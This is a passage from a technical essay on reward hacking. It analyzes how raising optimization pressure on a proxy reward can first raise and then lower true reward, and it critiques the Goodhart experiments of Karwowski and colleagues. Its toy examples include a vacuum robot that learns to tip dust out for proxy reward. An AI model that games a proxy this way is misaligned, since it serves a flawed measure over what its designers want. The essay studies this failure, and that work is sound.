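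True reward can change direction more than once as β increases. Suppose there are 500 duds, 400 good actions and 100 exploits, plus one rare action with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 1. True reward rises to 0.475 near β = 0.83 as good actions replace duds, falls to 0.283 near β = 2.97 as exploits replace good actions, then climbs toward 1 as the rare action replaces exploits. This contradicts a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which states that, for a class of policies that includes softmax, any bounded true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. The paper calls the setting beyond which true reward declines the hacking threshold. A designer who sees true reward fall cannot conclude from the curve alone that it will keep falling.

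### From one decision to many

When the agent makes a series of decisions, the advantage takes the place of the difference between an action's reward and the average. The result comes from work on the natural policy gradient, a training method that Sham Kakade proposed in 2001. An ordinary policy gradient looks for the change in a policy's parameters that raises return fastest for its size. The natural version measures the size of a change by how much behavior shifts, using KL divergence in each state weighted by how often the agent is there. In the idealized case, with exact advantages and infinitely small steps, this gives

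d log π(a | s)/dt = A(s, a)

where t is training time and A is the advantage under the current policy.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the policy at time t is exactly the one that maximizes

J₁(π) − (1/t) · D(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and D is the discounted sum of KL divergences from it along the agent's path. So 1/t plays the role of the entropy coefficient, and training time is β. (They multiply returns by 1 − γ, and the formulas here use ordinary returns instead.) The theorem requires that the starting policy give every action some probability and that the agent be able to visit every state.

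A short calculation shows why. The optimal policy for a given β satisfies

log π(a | s) = log π₀(a | s) + βQ(s, a) − βV(s)

where Q and V are soft values that include the KL penalty. As before, β times a soft value is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, so its slope in β is the ordinary expected return of the best policy. The slopes of βQ and βV are therefore the ordinary action value and state value, and their difference is the ordinary advantage. This gives d log π/dβ = A₁, which is the natural policy gradient equation with β in place of t. Müller and Cayci reach the same result through the geometry of occupancy measures, where return is linear.

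Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write the MCE policy as exp(A/α), where A is a soft advantage. The soft advantage determines the policy at a given coefficient, while the ordinary advantage determines how the policy changes with the coefficient.

The slope of true return follows. If the agent shifts a little probability toward an action in state s, its true return changes by that amount times the discounted time it spends in s, times the action's true advantage A₀. The shift for each action is π(a | s)A₁(s, a) per unit of β, and time in the state multiplied by π is the occupancy measure, so

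dJ₀/dβ = Σ η(s, a) A₀(s, a) A₁(s, a)

For a single decision, this is again the covariance. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a version for one state, with later behavior held fixed. In that paper, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, and the log of the ratio of their probabilities takes the place of the proxy advantage. If this log ratio has a negative covariance with the value of each action under some reward, moving the student toward the teacher lowers that reward.

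In the vacuum robot example, the sum changes sign. Under the uniform policy, the proxy advantages of docking, sweeping and tipping are −2.5, 0.75 and 1.75, and the true advantages are −1.5, 1.25 and 0.25. The products are 3.75, 0.94 and 0.44, and each action has an occupancy of ½, so true return initially rises by 2.56 per unit of β. Nearly three quarters of this increase comes from docking less.

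Close to full pressure, the robot almost always tips. Docking then has a proxy advantage of about −6 and a true advantage of about −2, so their product is about 12. Sweeping has a proxy advantage of about −1 and a true advantage of about +1, so their product is about −1. However, the probability of docking shrinks roughly like e^(−6β), while that of sweeping shrinks only like e^(−β). When the products are weighted by probability, sweeping therefore dominates the sum, and true return falls.

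### What real training changes

Because β is linked to training time, early stopping and a large coefficient α lead to the same policy. A designer who sets a positive α and also trains for a limited time limits the optimization pressure in two ways.

For a single decision, the combined effect can be worked out exactly. If an agent starts from the uniform policy and follows the natural gradient of reward plus α times entropy, its policy at time t is a softmax with inverse temperature

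β(t) = (1 − e^(−αt))/α

When t is small, β is approximately equal to t, and α has little effect. Later, β levels off at 1/α. In the ten-action example, a designer who sets α = 0.2 would expect a β of 5 and a true reward of 0.026. At t = 1, however, β is only 0.91 and the true reward is 0.471, almost at its peak. β takes until t ≈ 11.5 to reach 90% of its limit, and it takes longer when α is smaller.

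Actual algorithms also take finite steps. With step size h, the natural policy gradient multiplies each probability by exp(hA) and rescales. For a single decision, k steps give exactly β = hk. Over several decisions, the advantages change between updates, so large steps leave the path of optimal policies.

Müller and Cayci's equations adjust every state separately, but a neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update meant for one state also changes behavior in others. Training also estimates the advantages from a limited number of trials, which makes them noisy. An ordinary gradient on softmax scores multiplies each action's update by its current probability, so the scores of rare actions change more slowly than under the natural gradient, and the policy can pass through different mixtures of actions on its way to the optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO, a widely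 used training algorithm, approximates the softmax solution when it runs close to convergence with a flexible enough model.

A different problem arises when the reference policy moves, as it does in training schemes that penalize divergence from a recent version of the model instead of the original. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) analyzes this for diffusion models, a type of generative model, and finds that the effect of the reward accumulates from round to round until the output concentrates on the highest-scoring results. If each round of training on the ten actions had β = 0.2 relative to the round before, four rounds would take the agent to the peak and 25 would take it to β = 5, even though the coefficient never changed. If the reference is a moving average of the model's parameters, the pressure builds more slowly and the exact softmax form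 no longer holds.

### How fast proxy return approaches its maximum

With a KL penalty, the earlier bound on the shortfall in an MCE policy's return becomes α times the KL divergence from the starting policy to the nearest optimal policy. Müller and Cayci cite this as the standard estimate. In the ten-action example, that divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, so at β = 5 the bound is 0.46, while the true shortfall is 0.027. Müller and Cayci also give a sharper form that subtracts the divergence from the starting policy to the MCE policy, which lowers the bound to (2.303 − 2.142)/5 = 0.032.

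The standard bound suggests that halving α halves the shortfall. Müller and Cayci show that it shrinks much faster, in proportion to

exp(−Δ/α)

apart from a factor that grows like a power of 1/α. They prove a lower bound with the same exponential, so no better rate is possible in general. Δ is the smallest amount of value an agent can lose by taking one suboptimal action and then behaving optimally. To find it, one takes the gap between the best Q* and each lower Q* in every state, and picks the smallest. Both the ten-action task (2 − 1) and the vacuum robot (6 − 5) have Δ = 1.

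As β grows, the logarithm of each suboptimal action's probability eventually falls at a rate equal to that action's gap, so the action with the smallest gap fades last and sets the overall rate. For the ten actions, the four good ones account for nearly all of the remaining shortfall, which is about 4e^(−β). If the exploit's proxy reward were 1.1 instead of 2, Δ would be 0.1, and β would have to be ten times as large for the good actions to fade as much. Since Δ is a minimum over all states, a minor decision in a state the agent rarely visits can determine the rate for the whole task.

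The exponential upper bound is mainly informative at high pressure. With the constants in the theorem, it is about 3 for the ten actions at β = 5, although the shortfall can never exceed 2. It is tighter than the standard bound only above β ≈ 9. The bound is useful for its shape, which flattens out once β is several times 1/Δ. Müller and Cayci prove that the policy also converges exponentially, so true return settles at its final level quickly too. By β = 5, the ten-action agent has already lost 94% of the true reward it had at its peak.

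Their results also show that leaving an entropy bonus on slows the agent down in this setting, because it has exact advantages and doesn't need to explore. Without a bonus, the natural policy gradient has an error of about exp(−Δhk) after k steps of size h. With a bonus, the policy approaches its regularized optimum at a rate of about exp(−αhk), and that optimum falls short of the unregularized one by about exp(−Δ/α). Raising α speeds up convergence but increases the shortfall. The two errors are equal when α = √(Δ/(hk)), and the total error then shrinks exponentially in the square root of the number of steps.

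### A Boltzmann agent that does worse under more pressure

The monotonicity proof does not carry over to Boltzmann-rational policies, because they do not maximize return plus entropy when there are several decisions. An undiscounted task with two decisions is enough for a counterexample. The agent can go Left for a reward of 0.9, or go Right and choose among 100 options, one with a reward of 1 and 99 with a reward of 0. The last column of the table shows a policy penalized by α times its KL divergence from uniform choice in each state it visits.

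| β | Boltzmann return | MCE return | Return with KL penalty from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.455 | 0.019 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0.442 | 0.047 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.114 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 0.480 | 0.250 | 0.846 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.903 |

The Boltzmann return falls from 0.455 to a low of about 0.440 near β = 1.45, and does not recover until β is about 2.5. Q* is 1 for Right and 0.9 for Left because it assumes the agent will find the one good option after going Right, so raising β makes the agent more likely to go Right. At β = 1, the probability of going Right has risen from 0.5 to 0.525, but the agent then picks the good option less than 3% of the time. Its expected return from Right is therefore only 0.027, far less than it would get from Left. Only at higher β does it pick the good option often enough to make Right the better choice.

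The fault is that a Boltzmann policy shifts probability according to Q*, while the effect on return depends on the action's value under the current policy. At β = 0, the first choice contributes ¼ × 0.1 × (0.01 − 0.9) = −0.022 to the slope of the return. The second contributes only +0.005, from the agent getting a little better at finding the good option, so the total is negative. If the policy shifted probability according to its own advantages, neither contribution would be negative.

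The claim by Karwowski and colleagues that return increases with optimization pressure is therefore correct for their MCE definition but wrong in general for their Boltzmann one. In this task, the true return on a Goodhart curve would dip even if the proxy were identical to the true reward, so the dip would give no information about the proxy. The final return is still 1, so the Goodhart drop would be zero.

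### What zero pressure means

The MCE return in the table rises at every step, but it starts at 0.019, far below the 0.455 of an agent that chooses uniformly. As α grows without limit, the MCE policy approaches the one with the most causal entropy, which favors states with many options. Going Right leads to a choice with up to log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats of entropy, while going Left leads to no further choice. In the limit, the agent goes Right with probability 100/101, which makes all 101 outcomes equally likely, so it almost never gets the reliable 0.9 from going Left. A Boltzmann policy does not favor states with more options, and at β = 0 it is uniform in every state.

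With a penalty on KL divergence from the uniform policy, a large coefficient again gives a near-uniform policy. In a state with n actions, the divergence is log n minus the policy's entropy there. An agent that chooses uniformly therefore incurs no penalty, whether it has 100 options or none, and has no reason to seek out choices for their own sake. The same approach works with other reference policies. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) restates the known result that, for a single choice, the optimal policy is proportional to the reference probability times exp(R₁/α), which returns to the reference as α grows.

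At β = 10, the KL-penalized policy earns less than the other two. Singling out one option among 100 moves it 4.61 nats from uniform, which carries a penalty of 0.46 at α = 0.1. Going Right earns at most 0.1 more than going Left, so the agent mostly goes Left and earns 0.9. It prefers Right only when β is above about 46. The MCE agent has no such penalty and favors Right at every β, choosing it with a probability of about 0.73 at β = 10.

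The two penalties are more closely related than the table shows. Plain causal entropy equals its maximum possible value minus the discounted KL divergence from the maximum-entropy policy. MCE therefore also penalizes divergence from a starting point, which is its own zero-pressure policy, so Müller and Cayci's theorems apply to MCE as Karwowski and colleagues define it, as long as π₀ is the policy with the most causal entropy.

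If every action in a task leads to equally many future choices, the maximum-entropy policy is uniform and the distinction disappears. The distinction can remain in tasks that can end early, such as the gridworlds of Karwowski and colleagues, where an episode ends when the agent reaches either of two corners. Unless the agent keeps collecting entropy after the episode ends, an MCE agent under no optimization pressure will tend to avoid those corners, whatever the proxy reward there.

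Likewise, the MCE vacuum robot at zero pressure docks with probability 17% at each step, instead of 33%. Its true return is then 2.12, compared with 1.50 for the uniform robot, even though the proxy has influenced neither. From there, its true return rises by only 0.53, to a peak of about 2.65. The Boltzmann robot starts from the uniform policy, and its true return rises by 1.12, to a peak of 2.62. A designer using the MCE scale would therefore credit the proxy with less than half as much improvement as one using the Boltzmann scale.

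## What the coefficient does not hold fixed

A designer who compares two tasks at the same α assumes that it represents the same optimization pressure in both. The designer can test this by writing a single task in different ways and checking whether the same behavior keeps the same coefficient. In the ten-action task, true reward peaks at α = 1.24, or λ = 0.29, and most of the changes below move that peak.

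### The units of reward

Suppose the designer multiplies the proxy by 10, so that a good action is worth 10 and the exploit 20. Softmax depends only on reward divided by α, so each earlier policy now occurs at a coefficient ten times as large. This also holds over many decisions, because maximizing 10J + 10αH is the same as maximizing J + αH, and Q* also grows tenfold. The policy and true reward at the peak are unchanged, but the peak moves to α = 12.4, or λ = 0.000004.

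This matters for anyone who tests a fixed range of settings. If the designer tries values of λ from 0.01 to 0.99, as Karwowski and colleagues did, the first policy on the rescaled graph is already past the peak, so true reward starts at 0.30 and only falls. If the designer had divided the proxy by 100 instead, the same range would end just after the peak, and the measured Goodhart drop would be less than 0.005, although the full drop is 0.47.

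Behavior alone determines only the product of β and the reward scale, not their separate values. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that a claim about the right temperature is meaningless unless the reward scale is fixed. He adds that a designer who tunes both the scale of a learned reward and the weight on its KL penalty is searching two dimensions when one would be enough.

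Normalizing the rewards removes the effect of their units, but it makes the scale depend on the worst option. When Karwowski and colleagues define the Goodhart drop, they assume that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best a return of 1. If the agent also optimizes the normalized proxy, the ten-action peak is at α = 0.62 whatever units the designer used. Adding one action with a proxy reward of −100 stretches the range before normalization from 2 to 102 and moves the peak to α = 0.012. The agent almost never takes this action at the peak, so its behavior there is practically the same as before.

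### Adding to the reward

Some additions to the reward do not change the policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that, for any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Designers use this method, called potential-based shaping, to give an agent hints along the way. Over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting state (Φ must be zero wherever the task ends). Every action value in a state therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), which does not change the softmax probabilities. The argument applies to soft values as well as to Q*, so each family's policy stays the same at every α.

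For the vacuum robot, let Φ be 4 on the floor and 0 in the dock. Sweeping now earns 0, tipping earns 1 and docking earns −4. Q* falls by 4 for each action, from 0 to −4 for docking, from 5 to 1 for sweeping and from 6 to 2 for tipping, so the gaps between the values stay the same.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if the task never ends, but the robot's task can end. If the designer subtracts 5 from each reward, docking and sweeping both have a Q* of −5, and tipping has −4. Always tipping is still the best policy, but docking is no longer 5 units worse than sweeping. Under the Boltzmann definition, true return then rises steadily from 1.50 to 2.00, and the Goodhart drop of 0.62 disappears.

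The constant penalizes every step the robot spends outside its dock, so the new proxy ranks policies differently from the old one. If the penalty of 5 per step continued after docking, the gaps would return to their original values. A designer who adds a small penalty per step to make an agent hurry therefore changes the proxy, and cannot compare the curves from before and after at equal α.

### Listing an action more than once

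Now suppose the list of ten actions contains the exploit five times, under five names. The agent can do exactly what it could do before, but true reward becomes

4e^β / (5 + 4e^β + 5e^(2β))

which is highest at β = 0. The initial rise has vanished. True reward starts at 0.286 and falls from there, so a designer would conclude that this proxy is harmful from the first moment. In general the peak is where e^(2β) equals the number of duds divided by the number of exploits, and padding the list can move it anywhere. With 50 duds and one exploit, for instance, it is at β = 1.96.

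Listing an action n times has the same effect as raising its reward by α log n. At α = 1, five copies of the exploit together receive as much probability as a single action with a reward of 3.61. Because this increase shrinks as α falls, copies distort a curve most at its low-pressure end, where the peak tends to be.

Economists call this weakness of Luce's rule the red-bus/blue-bus problem. They call the fixed odds that cause it independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the city paints half its buses blue, the rule predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. In Pitis's version for language models, ten paraphrases of one answer compete with a single different answer. All eleven are equally good, so softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. *LESS is More* (2020), which models human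 movements for robotics, cites several extensions of Luce's rule that handle duplicates by grouping similar options.

The problem also affects trained agents. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, placed an agent in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid, with a goal worth 1 in the top left corner and a limit of 100 steps. They gave it n copies of the action "Right". As n grew, soft actor-critic stopped reaching the goal and wandered near its starting point. This is probably partly a failure of exploration, since an agent that never finds the goal has no reward to learn from. In their simulated robot tasks, correcting for redundant actions helped when reward was rare and made little difference when it was frequent.

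Their correction replaces the entropy of actions with the entropy of the next state. In a deterministic task, this amounts to merging all actions that lead to the same next state. The correction suits exploration, but it would not give a usable scale of optimization pressure. Sweeping and tipping both leave the vacuum robot on the floor, so the robot could stop sweeping without losing any entropy, and it would choose tipping instead of sweeping at every α.

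A better reply is to use a reference policy. If the original reference gave the exploit a probability of 0.1, each of the five copies gets 0.02. The agent's probabilities are proportional to the reference probabilities times exp(βR₁), so the copies together have the same weight as the single exploit did, which restores the whole original curve. But someone has to decide which actions are copies. This is easy for identical actions, but paraphrases differ a little and may differ in true reward.

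The nested logit model, which McFadden published in 1978, allows for degrees of similarity. It groups similar actions into nests and uses one inverse temperature within a nest and a lower one between nests. When the second is half the first, five identical copies count as √5 ≈ 2.24 actions instead of 5. But the model requires reporting two coefficients and the grouping. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality, and these can also handle copies. If the agent makes the same error about every copy of an option, adding copies doesn't change how often it chooses that option.

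### Longer tasks and tasks that end

Even when the rewards and actions stay the same, the meaning of α depends on the discount factor γ, which sets how far ahead the agent looks. The table shows the Boltzmann vacuum robot at three values of γ.

| γ | Value lost by docking | Proxy return at α = 5 (share of best) | β at the peak | Goodhart drop (share of range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 64% | 0.62 | 15% |
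| 0.9 | 30 | 84% | 0.23 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 85% | 0.038 | 24% |

Tipping beats sweeping by 1 unit at every γ, because the robot keeps working either way. Docking gives up all future dust, which a patient robot values more. At the same α, a patient robot is therefore much less likely to dock, but no more likely to choose tipping over sweeping. Very low pressure is enough for it to learn not to dock, and after that only the harmful part of the proxy is left to learn. As γ increases, the α at the peak rises from less than 2 to about 26.

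Pitis's general bound on the shortfall of an MCE policy's return is α log n/(1 − γ), for n actions. This bound is 50 times larger at γ = 0.99 than at 0.5, but the robot's best return also grows like 1/(1 − γ), so the bound stays the same as a share of that return. If a task only repeats the same isolated choice, the MCE policy for a given α doesn't depend on γ, but the horizon matters when a choice has lasting consequences.

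The entropy bonus that makes an MCE robot slow to dock can almost stop an agent from finishing a task, because finishing gives up all future bonuses. For example, in a task with γ = 0.9, an agent can either finish for a reward of 1 or make one of four idle moves worth nothing. An agent that chooses at random earns 0.71 on average. At α = 1, a Boltzmann agent finishes with probability 22% at each step. An MCE agent finishes with probability less than three in a million, because its idle moves can earn an entropy bonus of log 4 ≈ 1.39 per step, worth 13.9 in total after discounting. It earns almost no reward, and α has to fall to about 0.05 before it finishes with probability 50% at each step. If a penalty for KL divergence from uniform choice replaces the bonus, the agent at α = 1 finishes with probability 26% at each step.

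Pitis defends the bonus as the value of being able to choose rather than having an outcome imposed. He treats including it as a design decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose. That is a coherent thing to want in an agent, but it adds a second goal, and a measure of optimization pressure on the proxy should not include one.

Pitis also describes tasks that have no MCE policy when β is too low. Some actions, such as investments, can make the future count for more than the present, which means a discount factor above 1. His example has a safe action (reward 10, discount ½) and a risky one (reward −25, discount 2). The best policy never takes the risky action and has a value of 20. A softmax policy always gives the risky action some probability, and below β ≈ 0.38 the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution, so no MCE policy exists. Pitis avoids this by requiring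 that the future eventually stop mattering under every policy.

### Agents that are consistently wrong

So far the agent has followed its definition exactly, and only the description of the task has changed. Real agents also differ in what they know, and a single α represents all their shortcomings as randomness. An agent that has never discovered the exploit might always take the same good action. Its proxy and true rewards are both 1, and its choices have no randomness, so the α inferred from its entropy is zero. The softmax policy that best predicts its choices has β = 0.805, because that policy also has an average proxy reward of 1. But this is the policy at the peak, and its true reward is only 0.472.

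The opposite case is an agent that is random only where the choice makes no difference. An agent that picks evenly among five copies of the exploit has 1.61 nats of entropy but is fully optimal for the proxy.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the maximum-entropy derivation of softmax to a person who settles for a given shortfall in expected reward. On that reading, β reflects the size of the shortfall but not its cause, so a fitted β cannot distinguish a careless agent from one that plans shallowly if both fall short by the same amount.

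*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) tested this on simulated agents that planned to different depths. A Boltzmann model fitted to their behavior showed no significant difference in temperature between them, while a model with an explicit planning budget recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The second model had an advantage because it was also used to generate the behavior. The result still shows that agents can differ greatly in how well they plan without differing significantly in fitted temperature.

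### Other ways to mark the axis

If α is unreliable across tasks, the designer can keep the same policies and label them with a different measure. One is the share of the available proxy gain that a policy has achieved, from 0% for the uniform policy to 100% for the best one. MacDermott and colleagues index their policies by expected reward for a similar reason. A second is the KL divergence from the uniform policy. A third is the number of bits of optimization, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008. In the ten-action task, the exploit is the best of ten and scores log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, a good action is in the top half and scores 1 bit, and a dud scores 0.

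The table shows where the peak falls on each axis when the designer changes the task. The figures for bits are averages over the agent's choices.

| Version of the task | α | Share of proxy gain | KL (nats) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.24 | 29% | 0.17 | 1.35 |
| Proxy multiplied by 10 | 12.4 | 29% | 0.17 | 1.35 |
| Extra action worth −100 | 1.24 | 91% | 0.26 | 1.49 |
| Exploit listed five times | ∞ | 0% | 0 | 0.71 |
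| Same choice made ten times | 1.24 | 29% | 1.66 | 13.5 |

Unlike α, all three replacements are unaffected by the units of reward. The share of proxy gain is a poor measure when the task contains a terrible option, because merely avoiding that option then accounts for most of the gain. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reports the same weakness in a measure that counts utility from the worst outcome upward. The paper also considers converting utilities to probabilities with a softmax and counting bits from those, but doubling the utilities then doubles the bits.

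All four axes fail the test of copies because each relies on a uniform reference, which gives the exploit more total probability when it is copied. Splitting the exploit's original reference probability among its copies returns all four to their original values. The choice of reference therefore matters more here than the choice of axis.

KL and bits grow with the number of decisions, while α and the share of proxy gain do not. For the vacuum robot, the KL divergence at the peak rises from about 0.75 nats at γ = 0.5 to about 40 at γ = 0.99. Dividing by the robot's discounted time on the floor gives similar values, 0.38 and 0.41 nats per step. The share of proxy gain at the peak is also fairly stable, at 75% and 83%. But an average per step can mislead if only one decision in a hundred affects the reward.

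Measured in bits, the uniform policy's optimization pressure already averages 0.73, because random choices sometimes lead to good outcomes. Bits also depend only on how outcomes are ranked, so they stay the same if the exploit's proxy reward falls from 2 to 1.1, even though the agent then gains much less by taking the exploit.

Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a deeper objection, that the size of a target is a poor measure of the effort needed to hit it. Printing ten million identical binary digits, all ones or all zeros, scores 9,999,999 bits and takes a line of code. Printing ten million digits that encode a pleasant song is far harder but scores less, because many more strings would qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy only to someone who can see its solution, and that it would be the harder one for blind search. Another reader imagined a machine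 whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads. The machine can score about one bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and then devotes enormous resources to checking that the coin is gone.

The axes also differ for mistaken agents. An agent that always takes a dud and one that always takes the exploit both have a KL of 2.30 nats, so KL does not distinguish failure from success. The share of proxy gain does (−43% for the dud, 100% for the exploit), and so do bits (0 and 3.32). But the share of proxy gain is 29% both for the agent that always takes the same good action, whose true reward is 1, and for the softmax policy at the peak, whose true reward is 0.472.

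Recording KL along with proxy return would expose that difference. Softmax reaches a proxy reward of 1 with the least possible divergence from uniform, 0.17 nats, while the agent that always takes the same good action earns the same reward with a divergence of 2.30 nats. From a gap that large, the designer can tell that the agent is not on the softmax curve, so the curve's true reward can't be used to predict what this agent will earn.

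## Experiments in small decision processes

Hand-built tasks such as the ten-action one show that a Goodhart drop can happen, but not how often. Karwowski and colleagues ran thousands of experiments on randomly generated tasks, all small enough for a computer to find each policy almost exactly. They found a drop in about a fifth of the experiments, explained it with a geometric argument, and derived a rule from that argument for when to stop optimizing.

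### Random tasks with random rewards

The experiments use four kinds of environment. In the gridworlds, the agent moves on a square grid up to 14 cells wide, and the episode ends when it reaches either of two opposite corners. The cliff environment is a grid with a cliff along its bottom row, and any move next to the cliff has a 50% chance of ending in a fall. The random MDPs have between 2 and 512 states and random transition probabilities. In the trees, each action leads down one of two branches, and half of the leaves end the episode while the others return the agent to the root.

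Each reward depends only on the state the agent enters. In most environments, states that end the episode have a random reward between 0 and 1, and all other states have a random reward between −1 and 0. Falling off the cliff carries a penalty of up to 5. Some gridworlds also contain a zero-reward path between the corners.

To make proxies, the researchers drew two rewards from the same distribution, set between 10% and 90% of the values to zero, and treated one of the two as the true reward. Each proxy is a mixture:

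R₁ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR′

Here R′ is the second reward, and t runs from 0 to 1. When t is small, the proxy is almost the same as the true reward, and at t = 1 it is another random reward. They made ten proxies from each pair and optimized them with value iteration under both definitions, at 27 levels of pressure and with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99.

This gave 30,400 data points, half for each definition. The number of independent cases is much smaller, because neighboring proxies from the same pair of rewards are very similar. If true reward falls for one, it will often fall for the next. The counts in the results fit a single pair for each combination of settings, which would mean between 1,520 and 3,040 pairs in all, depending on whether the two definitions shared them.

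### How often true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues call the Goodhart drop the normalized drop height. Their 2023 preprint defines it as the final true return minus the peak, which can never be positive, yet the text counts a drop whenever the measure is above zero. The version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, corrects the main definition but leaves the old sign in an appendix. Karwowski and colleagues also tried four more complicated measures, which correlated strongly with this one.

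In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward dropped at some point as optimization of the proxy increased to its maximum. The paper's introduction, however, describes such drops as occurring "with high probability".

Most of the drops were also small, with sizes that roughly follow an exponential distribution. The count includes drops of any size, and value iteration stopped once its estimates were changing by less than 0.001, so a few of the smallest drops could be numerical error. The measure is also positive when true reward falls from the start, as it did when the ten-action task listed the exploit five times. The paper argues that this should be rare for proxies reasonably close to the true reward.

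To learn what predicts the drop, the researchers generated new sets of random MDPs and varied one feature at a time. The first row of the table refers to the angle between the two rewards, which measures how differently they rank policies.

| Feature | Correlation with size of drop (r) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 | 8% |
| Share of reward values set to zero | −0.09 | 0.8% |
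| Discount factor | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.4% |
| Randomness of the environment | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Number of states | −0.01 | 0.01% |

More distant proxies have larger drops, but even the angle explains only 8% of the variance. If the angles are in radians, the fitted line predicts an average drop of about 1% of the range at 45° and 3% at 90°. The drop also begins later when the proxy is closer to the true reward (r = −0.34 between the angle and the λ of the peak).

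Every other correlation is tiny. The paper calls the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, and its p-value is below 10⁻⁸. But the p-values for most of these tests imply close to 10,000 data points, enough to make a negligible effect statistically significant, and they were calculated as if the ten proxies from each pair were independent. The number of states had no significant effect, even in a second test with larger environments.

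A feature can matter even if its correlation is low, because most experiments have a drop of exactly zero and a straight line fits such data badly. A feature could clearly affect whether a drop occurs while explaining little of its size. The discount factor should in theory matter more than its correlation suggests, since the vacuum robot's drop grew from 15% to 24% of the range as γ rose from 0.5 to 0.99. In a random MDP, however, an action rarely commits the agent to anything for long, so looking further ahead may matter less.

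### MCE against Boltzmann

Drops were about equally common whether optimization pressure was defined by maximal causal entropy or Boltzmann rationality, which is good evidence that the 19.3% figure does not depend on a peculiarity of one definition. It is weaker evidence that the two definitions are interchangeable, partly because they have little room to differ in these environments.

The largest differences in earlier sections came from states with very unequal numbers of options, such as a choice between a sure reward and a menu of 100. In these experiments no state has more than five actions, and within an environment every state has the same number except those that end an episode. The range of pressures also makes agreement between the two families more likely, because they approach the same policy at high pressure unless several actions tie, and 20 of the 27 settings appear to lie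 between λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.99.

The comparison is also between averages, so the two families could have the same overall rate even if their drops occur in different tasks. Even if the drops matched task by task, they could occur at different values of α, because drop height measures only how far true reward falls. Equal rates are therefore compatible with the earlier finding that the same α can mean different amounts of optimization in the two families.

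### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The geometric explanation starts from occupancy measures. For the vacuum robot with γ = ½, let d, s and t be the discounted frequencies of docking, sweeping and tipping. The robot starts on the floor, and returns there with half the weight after each sweep or tip. Its total time on the floor is therefore d + s + t = 1 + ½(s + t), which simplifies to

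d + ½s + ½t = 1

The three numbers satisfy one linear equation, so they lie on a plane, and because none of them can be negative, they fill a triangle. Its corners are "always dock" at (1, 0, 0), "always sweep" at (0, 2, 0) and "always tip" at (0, 0, 2). The uniform policy is inside the triangle, at (½, ½, ½). In general, the policies fill a flat-sided shape called a polytope, which has up to |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions for |S| states and |A| actions.

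Return is linear in occupancy, so each reward has a direction in which return rises fastest. The robot's occupancies all lie in a plane, so only the part of each reward within that plane matters. Projected onto the plane, the proxy reward is (−1.67, 1.17, 2.17) and the true reward is (−1, 1.5, 0.5). The angle between them is 36°.

The paper uses this angle as the distance between rewards. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its direction, and potential-based shaping only adds a component perpendicular to the plane, which the projection removes. The angle therefore avoids two of the problems that affect α. For a single decision, its cosine is the correlation coefficient between the two rewards, with each action counted equally. In the ten-action task, the correlation is 0.49 and the angle is about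 60°.

It fails when actions are duplicated. Listing the exploit five times raises the angle from 60° to exactly 90°, although the agent can do nothing new.

### Why true reward turns down

Suppose the robot starts from the uniform policy and follows steepest ascent, always changing its policy in the direction that raises proxy return fastest per unit of distance in the triangle. At first no edge of the triangle blocks it, so it moves straight along the projected proxy. The true reward is 36° from that direction, so true return rises too, as it would for any angle below 90°.

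The robot soon reaches the side of the triangle where it never docks, at the point (0, 0.85, 1.15). By then, proxy return has risen from 2.5 to 5.15, and true return from 1.5 to 2.85. Docking cannot decrease further, so the robot's path bends and follows the side toward "always tip". Along this side, the robot gradually replaces sweeping with tipping, which raises proxy return to 6 but lowers true return to 2.

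Whether true reward falls after a bend depends on the angles. The perpendicular to this side of the triangle is 14° from the proxy, so a true reward within 14° of the proxy, in either direction, would also rise along the side. The true reward here is 36° from the proxy, beyond that perpendicular, so it falls.

In a larger MDP the path meets many boundaries, one each time the agent stops taking an action in some state, and true reward could start to fall at any of these bends. Karwowski and colleagues prove that proxy return per unit of distance never increases along the path. If a later step gained more per unit than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier step to the end of the later one would also gain more per unit than the earlier step. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have followed it instead. The movement therefore points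 less and less toward the proxy, so it can point further away from the true reward. On some paths true reward never falls, which is consistent with the many experiments that had no drop.

The paper illustrates this with an example that has two states, two actions and two proxies. Only one of the proxies, R₂, produces a drop. In the tables of reward values, the other proxy is halfway between the true reward and R₂, up to rounding, so R₂ is farther from the true reward. This supports the explanation, but the text describes R₂ as the closer proxy, which would be a problem for the theory if it were correct.

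### Steepest ascent is not the MCE path

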